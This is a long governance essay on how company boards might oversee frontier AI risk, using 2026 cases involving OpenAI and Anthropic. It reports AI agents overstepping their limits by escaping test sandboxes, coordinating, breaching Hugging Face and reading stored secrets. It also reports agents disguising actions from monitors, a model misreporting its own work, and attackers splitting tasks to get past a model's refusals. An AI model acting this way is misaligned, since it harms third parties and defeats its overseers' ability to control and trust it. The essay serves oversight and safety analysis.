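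That rating determined which rules applied to Astra, but OpenAI still had to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The evidence on that question is harder to interpret. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber tests designed to trick it, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the remaining 8.5% failure rate, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of at least one success in ten attempts if each attempt were independent (1 − 0.915¹⁰).

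Astra has further layers of protection, which OpenAI switched off for that test. Suppose a second layer catches 95% of the requests that the model should have refused. The chance of success in ten attempts then falls to about 4%, but in 100 attempts it is still about 35%. The speed at which the company suspends suspicious accounts therefore matters a great deal. (These figures only illustrate the principle. Real attempts are not independent, and one success rarely gives an attacker everything needed for a serious attack.)

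OpenAI also looked for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that work across many requests. In its own searches, it found new ways to get help with attacks and added protections against them. Four private companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

OpenAI then limited who could use Astra's strongest cyber functions. It gave them first to a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. Paying customers would get Astra with full safeguards within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

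When asked for a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Defenders need such demonstrations to decide which flaws to repair first, but an attacker could use them to exploit those flaws. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader test of advanced cyber work, so some restrictions apply to vetted users too.

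A director with no background in computer security could have checked several parts of this decision:

- whether the inside and outside testers agreed, and what explained any difference
- whether the testers used the same version and safeguards that customers would get
- how many jailbreaks narrowly missed OpenAI's criteria for a serious one
- who approves applicants for Daybreak Blue, and how fast the company can remove one

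She would have needed help to judge whether the browser experiment was realistic, or whether the remaining risk was small enough. The US government's review could have offered a second opinion. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the government had asked for no changes, but the review is voluntary and is not official clearance, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

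It is unclear whether any director asked such questions. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on the safeguards and that the company's leadership decided they were sufficient. The company published four statements about Astra's safety between 7 August and 3 September, and none mentions the board of directors or its Safety and Security Committee.

The committee may still have played a part. When OpenAI gave it the power to delay releases, the company promised that its leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. Almost four weeks passed between the first warning and the launch, enough time for a briefing and a vote. But the delays that committee chair Zico Kolter described in court came before Astra, and Paul Christiano, who now has the most experience on the committee of evaluating dangerous models, joined only after the launch.

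### Claude Opus 5.5 and novel weapons

OpenAI decided that Astra had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had to judge Claude Opus 5.5 against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making existing weapons, while the higher threshold, CB-2, covers help with creating new ones. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Anthropic had reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5. It also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model and gave it the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. The finding that a model is CB-1 is fairly easy to accept, because it is cautious and brings protections. A board should spend more time on the claim that a model has not reached CB-2, because a mistake could leave a more dangerous model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

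Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can therefore be quite dangerous and still fall below the threshold. A board does not have to wait until a model reaches the threshold to be concerned, and could ask for stronger protections whenever the company describes a verdict as close.

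The evidence for these verdicts depends heavily on expert judgement. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the later Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic relied largely on labour-intensive evaluations of whether a model can replace or meaningfully speed up expert researchers. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR could find dated from May 2026. Human studies are probably more realistic than a multiple-choice test, but they are slow and hard for outsiders to repeat.

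The definition of CB-2 had also changed. An earlier version covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The new version covers models that could take the place of world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but from ConductAtlas's summary the new test looks harder to meet, since a model could greatly help a competent team without replacing the world's best specialists.

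Anthropic's directors could have influenced the new definition, whether or not they did, because changes to the company's policy need their approval. They should have voted on it before it applied to any model. Management was responsible for judging Opus 5.5 itself, and no vote on that judgment by the directors or trustees is publicly known.

A director who knew no biology could have asked how recent close verdicts came out under each definition. If a model passed under one and failed under the other, the "clarification" had changed the outcome. She could also have asked who took part in the human studies, and whether any of them disagreed with the conclusion.

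A board can also ask how the testers treated refusals, because a model may be able to answer a question correctly even if it refuses to. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory problems when OpenAI counted refusals as failures, and 90% when it counted them as successes. The expert baseline was 80%, so the scoring method determined whether Astra was above or below it. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is the safer choice for estimating what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

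### Misuse after release

After launch, the company has to find a few attackers among a very large number of ordinary users. An attacker can split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable and spread them over several conversations or accounts. OpenAI reviews accounts that its monitors flag and can restrict or ban them. A board has no useful role in decisions about individual accounts, but it can ask how long the company took to discover the worst cases and how much the attackers had achieved by then.

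Someone who stole the weights could bypass nearly all of these controls and run the model without monitors, bans or vetting, much as if the company had published it. Refusing to release a model does not prevent theft, because the weights exist as soon as training ends, and partially trained versions exist before that. OpenAI encrypted its saved copies of Astra and restricted access to them. A board that cares about misuse should therefore review security before a large training run and ask for the results of simulated thefts by both outsiders and employees.

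A company may also discover only later what its model can do. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower limit on Astra's abilities, because better prompts, further training or more time could reveal others. In the browser experiment, for example, the experts would have recorded a failure if they had stopped after 24 hours. Users have far more time than that, and some will build tools the testers never considered.

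In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used its programming tool Claude Code for espionage. Anthropic had discovered this in September and linked the group with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation.

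The attackers got past the model's refusals by pretending to work for a legitimate security company and by dividing the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks. Claude was less useful to them because it sometimes made things up, including login details that did not work. Anthropic investigated for about ten days, banned the accounts as it identified them and notified the organisations affected. The estimates are Anthropic's own, and it published few technical details that outsiders could use to check them.

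A careful board could have approved the original release and still have needed to reconsider it that September. The danger came from a combination of the model, the tools around it and a patient group of users, which a test of single requests would probably have missed. Anthropic's policy at the time listed cyberattacks only as a subject for further investigation and set no formal capability threshold for them, so directors who waited for a model to cross a threshold would have had no reason to meet.

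A board can avoid this by agreeing in advance on events that require it to review a model already in use. Reasonable triggers would include:

- a serious attack in which the model did much of the work
- a jailbreak that works across many kinds of dangerous request
- new tools or test results that put the model near a higher threshold
- suspected theft of the weights
- a plan to give many more people access to a restricted capability

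Each trigger needs a deadline and a person responsible for telling the board. In the espionage case, if management had been required to report within three days, the directors would have heard while the investigation was still going on. They could then have asked whether other customers were using the same methods, and whether to restrict the tool until the company knew. Managers should be free to ban accounts or switch off a feature without waiting for a board meeting.

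After a launch, a divided board normally leaves the model available. A board could reverse this default by approving the most dangerous functions for six months at a time, with access ending unless members renewed it. Customers would dislike depending on a product that might disappear, and the company would lose some sales. The board could reduce both problems by putting the time limit only on functions such as those in Daybreak Blue, where the users are few and already expect conditions.

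## How far can a board prevent unintended harm during training, testing and use?

A model can cause harm before release, while its developer is training it, testing it or using it internally. A board that reviews only releases has no reason to meet during any of these stages. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face during a test. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the directors would never have reviewed a decision to launch it.

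### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its customers' versions have, so that it could measure the models' full ability. This is sensible, but it means the least restrained version of a model exists inside the company.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the company launched tens of thousands of agents starting on 8 July. Roughly 1,200 of them found one another through an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of these later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) records that agents ran their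 own commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code between 11 and 13 July.

No person asked the agents to do any of this. Some of the test's tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had worked out how to produce the data that counts as proof of success, but they inferred that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check that, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

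METR's investigation provides good evidence about the agents but little about the managers. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. Most of what the public knows about who noticed the problem, and when, therefore comes from OpenAI.

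### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled July's outage were unaware of the message board's significance |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents communicating during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
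| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Evidence connected the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and told the public the next day |

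Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The decision to resume testing on 7 July probably did the most harm. Staff had repaired the weakness they knew about, but by early the next day agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

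The staff deserve some sympathy, because a model taking a hacking test will set off hacking alarms, and the right response is usually to continue the test. Their response to the May warning is harder to excuse, because that warning came from training runs in which agents had no legitimate reason to contact each other.

No public record shows the board's Safety and Security Committee making a decision at any of these points. OpenAI wrote that its repairs had gone through its "established safety governance processes" and named the committee as the body providing independent oversight. The committee may have reviewed the repairs, but outsiders cannot tell from this what it knew in May or June.

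### What the directors would have needed to know

In late May, the directors needed to know only that agents in training had reached the internet against the company's rules and were leaving each other messages. A director with no technical background and no understanding of the software flaw could then have asked why the agents were doing this, as well as how. The answer would have led the board to the impossible tasks and to training that sometimes rewarded cheating. Both problems remained after staff had rebuilt the service.

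Whether such a question could have come in time depends on how often the committee meets. Suppose it met every 28 days, on dates unrelated to the incident. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, about 46 days after the first warning, so the committee would have met at least once in between. Even a board this slow could therefore have acted on that warning if someone had passed it on. The chance of a meeting before the break-in would have been 50% after the alert of 27 June, with 14 days left, and about 21% after the discovery on 5 July, with six days left.

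The directors could also have asked which models were running with tools and without monitoring. OpenAI already had programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which it used on many of its training runs and most of its employees' coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had since improved the monitors' ability to spot exactly this kind of behaviour.

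Monitoring takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the amount at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. A board is well placed to decide how much the company will spend to reduce risk in this way, since the decision requires no view on how the monitors work.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept the largest planned run on hold until 28 August, when it says new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI writes "we" throughout its accounts of these decisions, so an outsider cannot tell from them whether the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee ordered the pause, or who agreed that the largest run could start.

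The new requirements did not prevent every escape. On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome, a Chinese technology site that summarised the company's account. Again, the published accounts do not identify the person or committee that decided on the halt.

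Still, OpenAI seems to have become much more willing to stop work. In June, on-call staff let a test continue after finding agents communicating against the rules. In September, the company stopped work on all its strongest models after one agent reached a public chatbot. A director could learn more about whether the company had learned the lessons of July by comparing these two responses than by reading a list of new procedures.

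The September pause also shows that a board ordering a pause would be asking its company to accept a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI later cited that disadvantage as a reason for common industry standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The argument is reasonable, but it comes from the management that would have to explain the lost time to investors. A committee barred from considering shareholders' profits in safety decisions, as OpenAI's is, should find it easier to order a pause before such standards exist.

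### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra was separate from the training pause. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, and worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission. She said it sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

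Researchers raised these concerns during internal testing, and the company acted on them. Jain explained the decision in public, but it is unclear from the interview whether she made it. Altman described it as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. If he is right, management's ordinary process worked without the board. The choice was relatively easy, though, because a model that ignores its users' wishes is also a poor product. Management would face a harder choice with a model that customers love and that misbehaves only in rare and dangerous situations.

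GPT-6 Astra had done very well on a similar measure only weeks earlier. OpenAI had used ExploitGym's hardest tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned problem. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. The next version was worse at staying within its permissions. Directors should therefore treat a good result as evidence about the version tested, and ask for new tests after each substantial round of training.

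A model with a perfect test score may still fail in rare cases. A model that misbehaves in 1% of such situations would pass all 300 of 300 independent tests about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If a company ran 20,000 agents in the same situation, about 200 of them would misbehave, and in July a few hundred agents were enough.

A model withheld from customers remains inside the company. OpenAI hopes to train the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra further and build later GPT-6 models from it. This may well be the best way to fix the problem, but during that work the remaining risk is in the research systems, where a decision about release has no effect.

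### Safety cases for training

OpenAI published its most detailed proposal for controlling risk during training, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). An earlier paper that brought the idea to AI, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), was written mainly with internal deployment in mind, so applying it before release is a small extension.

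OpenAI thinks that a company should have to produce structured safety documents before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The fullest account of the procedure is by Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn:

1. The team responsible for the run argues that it is safe, covering how the training discourages bad behaviour, what contains the model and how staff will monitor it.
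2. A different member of staff writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If staff discover something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they must begin a plan to pause every affected run.
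5. After a serious incident, the company investigates the cause and publishes what it found.

The individual vetoes are a strength because any one leader can block a dangerous run. Suppose each of three leaders has a 40% chance of recognising such a run and blocking it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 78% (1 − 0.6³). If blocking the run required two of the three, the chance would be about 35%. Real leaders are not independent, since they read the same documents and work towards the same launch. If they always agreed, three vetoes would give no more protection than one. The dissent report helps by giving them something to read that the training team did not write.

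All the named reviewers are managers. The Safety and Security Committee would have access to the safety cases, but in Bu's account it has no vote on them. OpenAI's directors could ask for a vote on the few most important runs, and the committee's approval right may already cover those runs.

The events of May show how a safety case could help and where it could fail. A case written that spring would have included the claim that agents in training could not reach the internet. It would probably have passed review, because OpenAI had tested the environment and believed it worked. By 26 May the claim was false, and an internal team had seen evidence of that at around the same time. Under the September guidelines, that evidence should have led to a pause. But the team would first have had to know that someone else's safety case depended on the claim, and whom to tell. A board could fairly easily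 check whether staff know these things by picking a claim from a current case and asking a few engineers what they would do if they found it was false.

OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has studied. thezvi is unsure that the guidelines would be enough, but thinks that a company that fully implemented them would be "miles ahead" of present practice. Both judgements seem right. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. The attack on Hugging Face took place during an evaluation, so a company that followed the guidelines exactly might not have written a safety case for that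 evaluation.

### Which training runs should need approval?

A board could require its approval for a company's largest training runs. There are few of them, and the company plans them well ahead, so even a committee that meets once a month could keep up. The board could also refuse or postpone a run before the company has spent most of the money.

Size is a poor guide to the danger of an accident, however. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already testing alongside it, so a rule that covered only the largest run of the year would probably have missed it. The test was dangerous because it combined strong hacking skills, tools, reduced safeguards and many attempts. A board could require approval for any run or test with that combination, but there may be dozens of these in a month. It would make more sense for the directors to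 write the rule and for a management safety group to apply it and give the directors a list of what it approved.

Capability thresholds do not fill this gap either. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists working autonomously for long periods, deliberately underperforming on tests and undermining safeguards among its "Research Categories". OpenAI judged that these abilities did not yet meet its criteria for full tracking, and it was still working out how they might cause harm and how to test for them. Yet these abilities matter most for unintended harm, and directors who wait for a report that a model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability may not learn about them.

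### Rules for internal use

A model in internal use may have access to the internet and the company's messages, code and infrastructure. A mistake could then damage the systems the company uses to build and monitor its next model. The people most exposed to this risk also find the model useful, so they have good reason to want it to have more access.

On 20 July, the day it connected its agents to Hugging Face, OpenAI published a good example of cautious internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees limited access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. Because the first group was small, the company could learn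 from the failures fairly safely. Since the original tests missed these failures, a board cannot rely on tests alone when it decides how widely employees may use a model.

Written rules have been slower to cover this stage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies its risk procedures to internal deployment only "in some cases", where a model might get around the mechanisms that oversee it. The committee's oversight of the safety review before internal use is also still optional. The directors could make it compulsory in a few defined cases, such as the first internal use of a model more capable than any the company has released, or giving a model the ability to change its own monitoring or training systems. For everything else, a regular list of which models employees are using, and with what access, would let the directors notice when a small trial had turned into general use.

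### Stop rules

The obvious objection is that boards act too slowly. The agents took about two days to go from first accessing Hugging Face's secrets to copying its code. A board that meets every few weeks could not have stopped them, and even an emergency meeting would have been a poor way to try.

But the directors can decide in advance what should stop a run, and leave staff or software to apply the rule. OpenAI's management adopted a rule of this kind after the attack. When monitors raise the most severe type of alert, they page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. ITHome reports that OpenAI has also built a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

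The timeline for 19 July gives an idea of what the rule might be worth. The first alert came at 12:03 and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. With a 30-minute limit they would have started at about 12:33, five hours earlier. During those five hours the agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. (The comparison flatters the rule a little. The alert concerned odd account activity, and staff might not have put it in the most severe category.)

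The rule's main effect is that on-call staff now need a reason to continue a test, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. When nobody is sure, the default is to stop.

Stopping a run makes sense when the chance that the danger is real, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is greater than the cost of stopping. Suppose a stop costs $2 million and a serious accident would cost the company $100 million. The company should stop whenever the chance is above 2%. If the same accident would also cost other people $10 billion, the right threshold is about 0.02%, a hundred times lower. Managers who count only their own company's losses will set the threshold too high, even if they calculate it correctly. That is a strong reason for directors with a duty to the public to set the threshold, or at least approve it.

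A low threshold brings many false alarms. If only one alert in 200 is real, staff will interrupt 199 safe runs for each one that needed stopping, and they will soon want to relax the rule or start dismissing alerts without reading them. This pressure will be greatest just before a launch. A board can require its consent before anyone loosens a stop rule, and can ask every month how many alerts arrived, how many led to a stop and who overrode the rest. It can also make clear that nobody will be punished for stopping a run that turns out to have been safe. An unannounced drill at night would show whether the people on call can stop a run.

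Stop rules also depend on accurate records. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors and graders. Both statements could be true if the two groups examined different records, but a director should ask which records the monitors use and whether an agent could alter them. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing transcripts in a form that nobody can change afterwards. That would help investigators, but it would not correct an entry that was false when recorded.

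### Conditions for restarting

A board's pace is much better suited to deciding whether to restart. The dangerous activity has stopped, so a few more days of discussion cost money but add no risk. Staff also face the most pressure over this decision, because every idle day visibly delays their research.

After the attack, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but its public accounts do not name those people. A board could require its own approval to restart a run after a breach of another organisation's systems or a loss of control over the company's own systems, and leave less serious cases to the management safety group.

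Whoever decides on the restart should ask why the model behaved as it did and ask for evidence that the repair holds when the same model tries to defeat it. At least one approver should have no responsibility for the project's schedule. Before the restart, staff should also check whether other runs share the weakness. In early July the responders could have described the flaw they had closed but could not have fully explained the model's behavior, because by OpenAI's account they did not yet understand what the message board meant.

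Testing resumed two days after the discovery on 5 July. A committee bound by the two days' notice that Meta's Oversight Board requires for remote meetings could still have met before testing resumed, if someone had called the meeting on the first day.

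## How does a board learn what it needs to know?

A director can call an emergency meeting only if she knows there is an emergency. Directors of AI companies learn about a model mostly from executives, who usually want the launch or training run they are describing. Their reports can omit a danger even if no one lies, because each manager who shortens a report cuts something, and doubts are easier to cut than results.

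Suppose a warning must pass through four people to reach the directors, and each passes it on 80% of the time. The warning then reaches them about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Adding a second route that works half the time would raise this to about 70% (1 − 0.59 × 0.5) if the two routes fail independently. If both run through the chief executive, their failures are not independent and the second route adds little.

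Directors who rely on one source of information will struggle to notice what it leaves out. In 2024, according to The Hindu's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, OpenAI's directors called Sam Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" after six months of nearly daily contact. Two former directors stood by the decision to dismiss him in 2023. The newer directors may have been right about him, but they could have confirmed it only by comparing what he told them with information from others, such as internal auditors, employees or outside assessors.

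### Internal audit

Internal auditors, a company's third line of defence, report directly to its board of directors. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argues that companies building the most advanced AI should have them. He writes that dangerous abilities can appear without anyone predicting or detecting them, that harm is hard to prevent once a model is in use, and that these companies do not seem to follow established good practice in managing risk.

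Schuett expects auditors to find practices that do not work and to give directors a more accurate picture of the risk. The auditors could also be a contact point for whistleblowers.

An auditor could do much of this without judging whether a model might help someone build a weapon. For example, she could pick 30 of the last quarter's security alerts at random and follow each from first message to last, noting who decided that work could continue and whether that person had the authority. If staff had mishandled one alert in ten, the sample would include at least one mishandled alert about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰), but if they had mishandled one in a hundred, it would do so only 26% of the time. Audits are therefore much better at finding bad habits than at finding a single disastrous mistake. OpenAI's staff underrated several warnings in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, which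 looks more like a habit than a single mistake.

Schuett also notes that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices. Directors can reduce the risk of capture by appointing the head of audit themselves, setting that person's pay and meeting them without executives present. Finding skilled auditors is harder, because few people understand both auditing and how AI models are trained, and those who do could probably earn more building models.

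### A route from employees to the board

Employees often know about a problem long before an auditor could find it, but the company controls what happens to them if they speak up. Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record* describes a 2024 letter in which current and former OpenAI employees asked AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board. They also wanted to be able to warn the public without fear of dismissal or a lawsuit. In May 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, OpenAI removed contract clauses that required employees to stay silent and that allowed the company to take back stock options it had already granted.

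An employee who gets a message to the board can still be punished for sending it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company dismissed him on a pretext because he had taken security concerns to the board. thezvi finds the claim credible in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Whether or not it is true, employees who believe it will be more reluctant to write to a director.

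Fear can quickly cut off reports from employees. Suppose that ten employees know of a serious problem and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 89%, but if fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, it falls to about 40%. If only three people know, the same change lowers the chance of a report from 49% to 14%, and a promise of anonymity protects them less because a manager could easily guess who made the report. Legal protection helps, but employees usually have to rely on it after losing their jobs.

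A usable reporting channel would bypass management and deliver reports to a director or to an auditor who answers to one. The directors would also need someone with the technical knowledge to check reports, since some will be mistaken and a few malicious.

### The letter from three dismissed researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang had helped to lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. On 8 October they published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had chosen these bodies because they oversee safety at the company.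 Of these bodies, only the committee could have required anything of the company's executives.

In their account, all three had followed the company's existing rules. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, while OpenAI was still writing its policies for such an investigation. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI models "monitorable", meaning that people can read a model's written reasoning and catch bad intentions in it. He said he had coordinated this with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the company to end that access when she no longer needed it. When she later opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. The three denied leaking a story to the press, and said nobody had asked them about a rumour that they had shared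 a board-level memo.

They ended with three recommendations:

1. OpenAI must keep its public promise to embed outside safety auditors, and must not use the dismissals as a pretext for dropping them.
2. It must preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models and, while safety depends on it, avoid developments that reduce it further.
3. It must support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside experts, with clear rules on how they may work together.

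OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduced. They said the company had dismissed the three because they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that its investigation had also found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. OpenAI said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. According to an internal memo quoted by thezvi, the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations.

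The researchers did not accept this explanation. Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

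An outsider cannot settle this, because OpenAI may have good reasons that it cannot publish. Employers often have legal grounds for keeping such matters private, but those grounds would not stop the Safety and Security Committee from reading the investigation file. None of the three bodies seems to have answered the letter in public, and the only known reply to a complaint about management came from management. The committee may have looked into the case privately. If it did, even a one-sentence statement saying so would show the remaining staff that the directors read letters sent to them.

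The case matters to the committee even if the dismissals were fair. The next time agents escape, investigators will need OpenAI's engineers to speak freely, and the engineers will want to know what they may say. The directors could ask to see the rules in writing and check them with a few of the people who have to follow them.

### Embedded assessors

Since GPT-4, outside experts have tested OpenAI's models before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it gave these experts early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. Such tests can show what a model is able to do but reveal little about the company, such as whether anyone there responds to warnings.

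For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies shared their most capable internal models with METR and explained how they used and monitored AI internally. METR sent each company a private report, and the companies approved which of their confidential information it could disclose. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it free use of their models.

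An embedded assessor goes further by working inside the company. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to test its monitoring system, as CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. The assessors still found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the assessors had not verified the repairs.

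So two people can find a lot in three weeks, even under escort. OpenAI received a 61-page report on what they found. The public got a broad summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. It is not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee read the full report.

On 12 September, after Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with METR and three other organisations that study AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi quote the main terms:

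| Assessor | What it examines | What it may use | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data and records of flagged behaviour | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, after redactions |
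| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, and safety case documents | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Its team of six will spend four months examining four claims, one of which is that models have not tried to undermine OpenAI during internal use. Evidence on that claim could give the directors the kind of warning they needed in May. OpenAI may withhold material because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees the team can interview.

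Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo that a monitor was off for a week in August. If she is not on the approved list, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her. Apollo can then publish what she says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would learn that something was missing, but not that the monitor had been off. Korbak's account of why he lost his job might also deter the engineer from saying anything.

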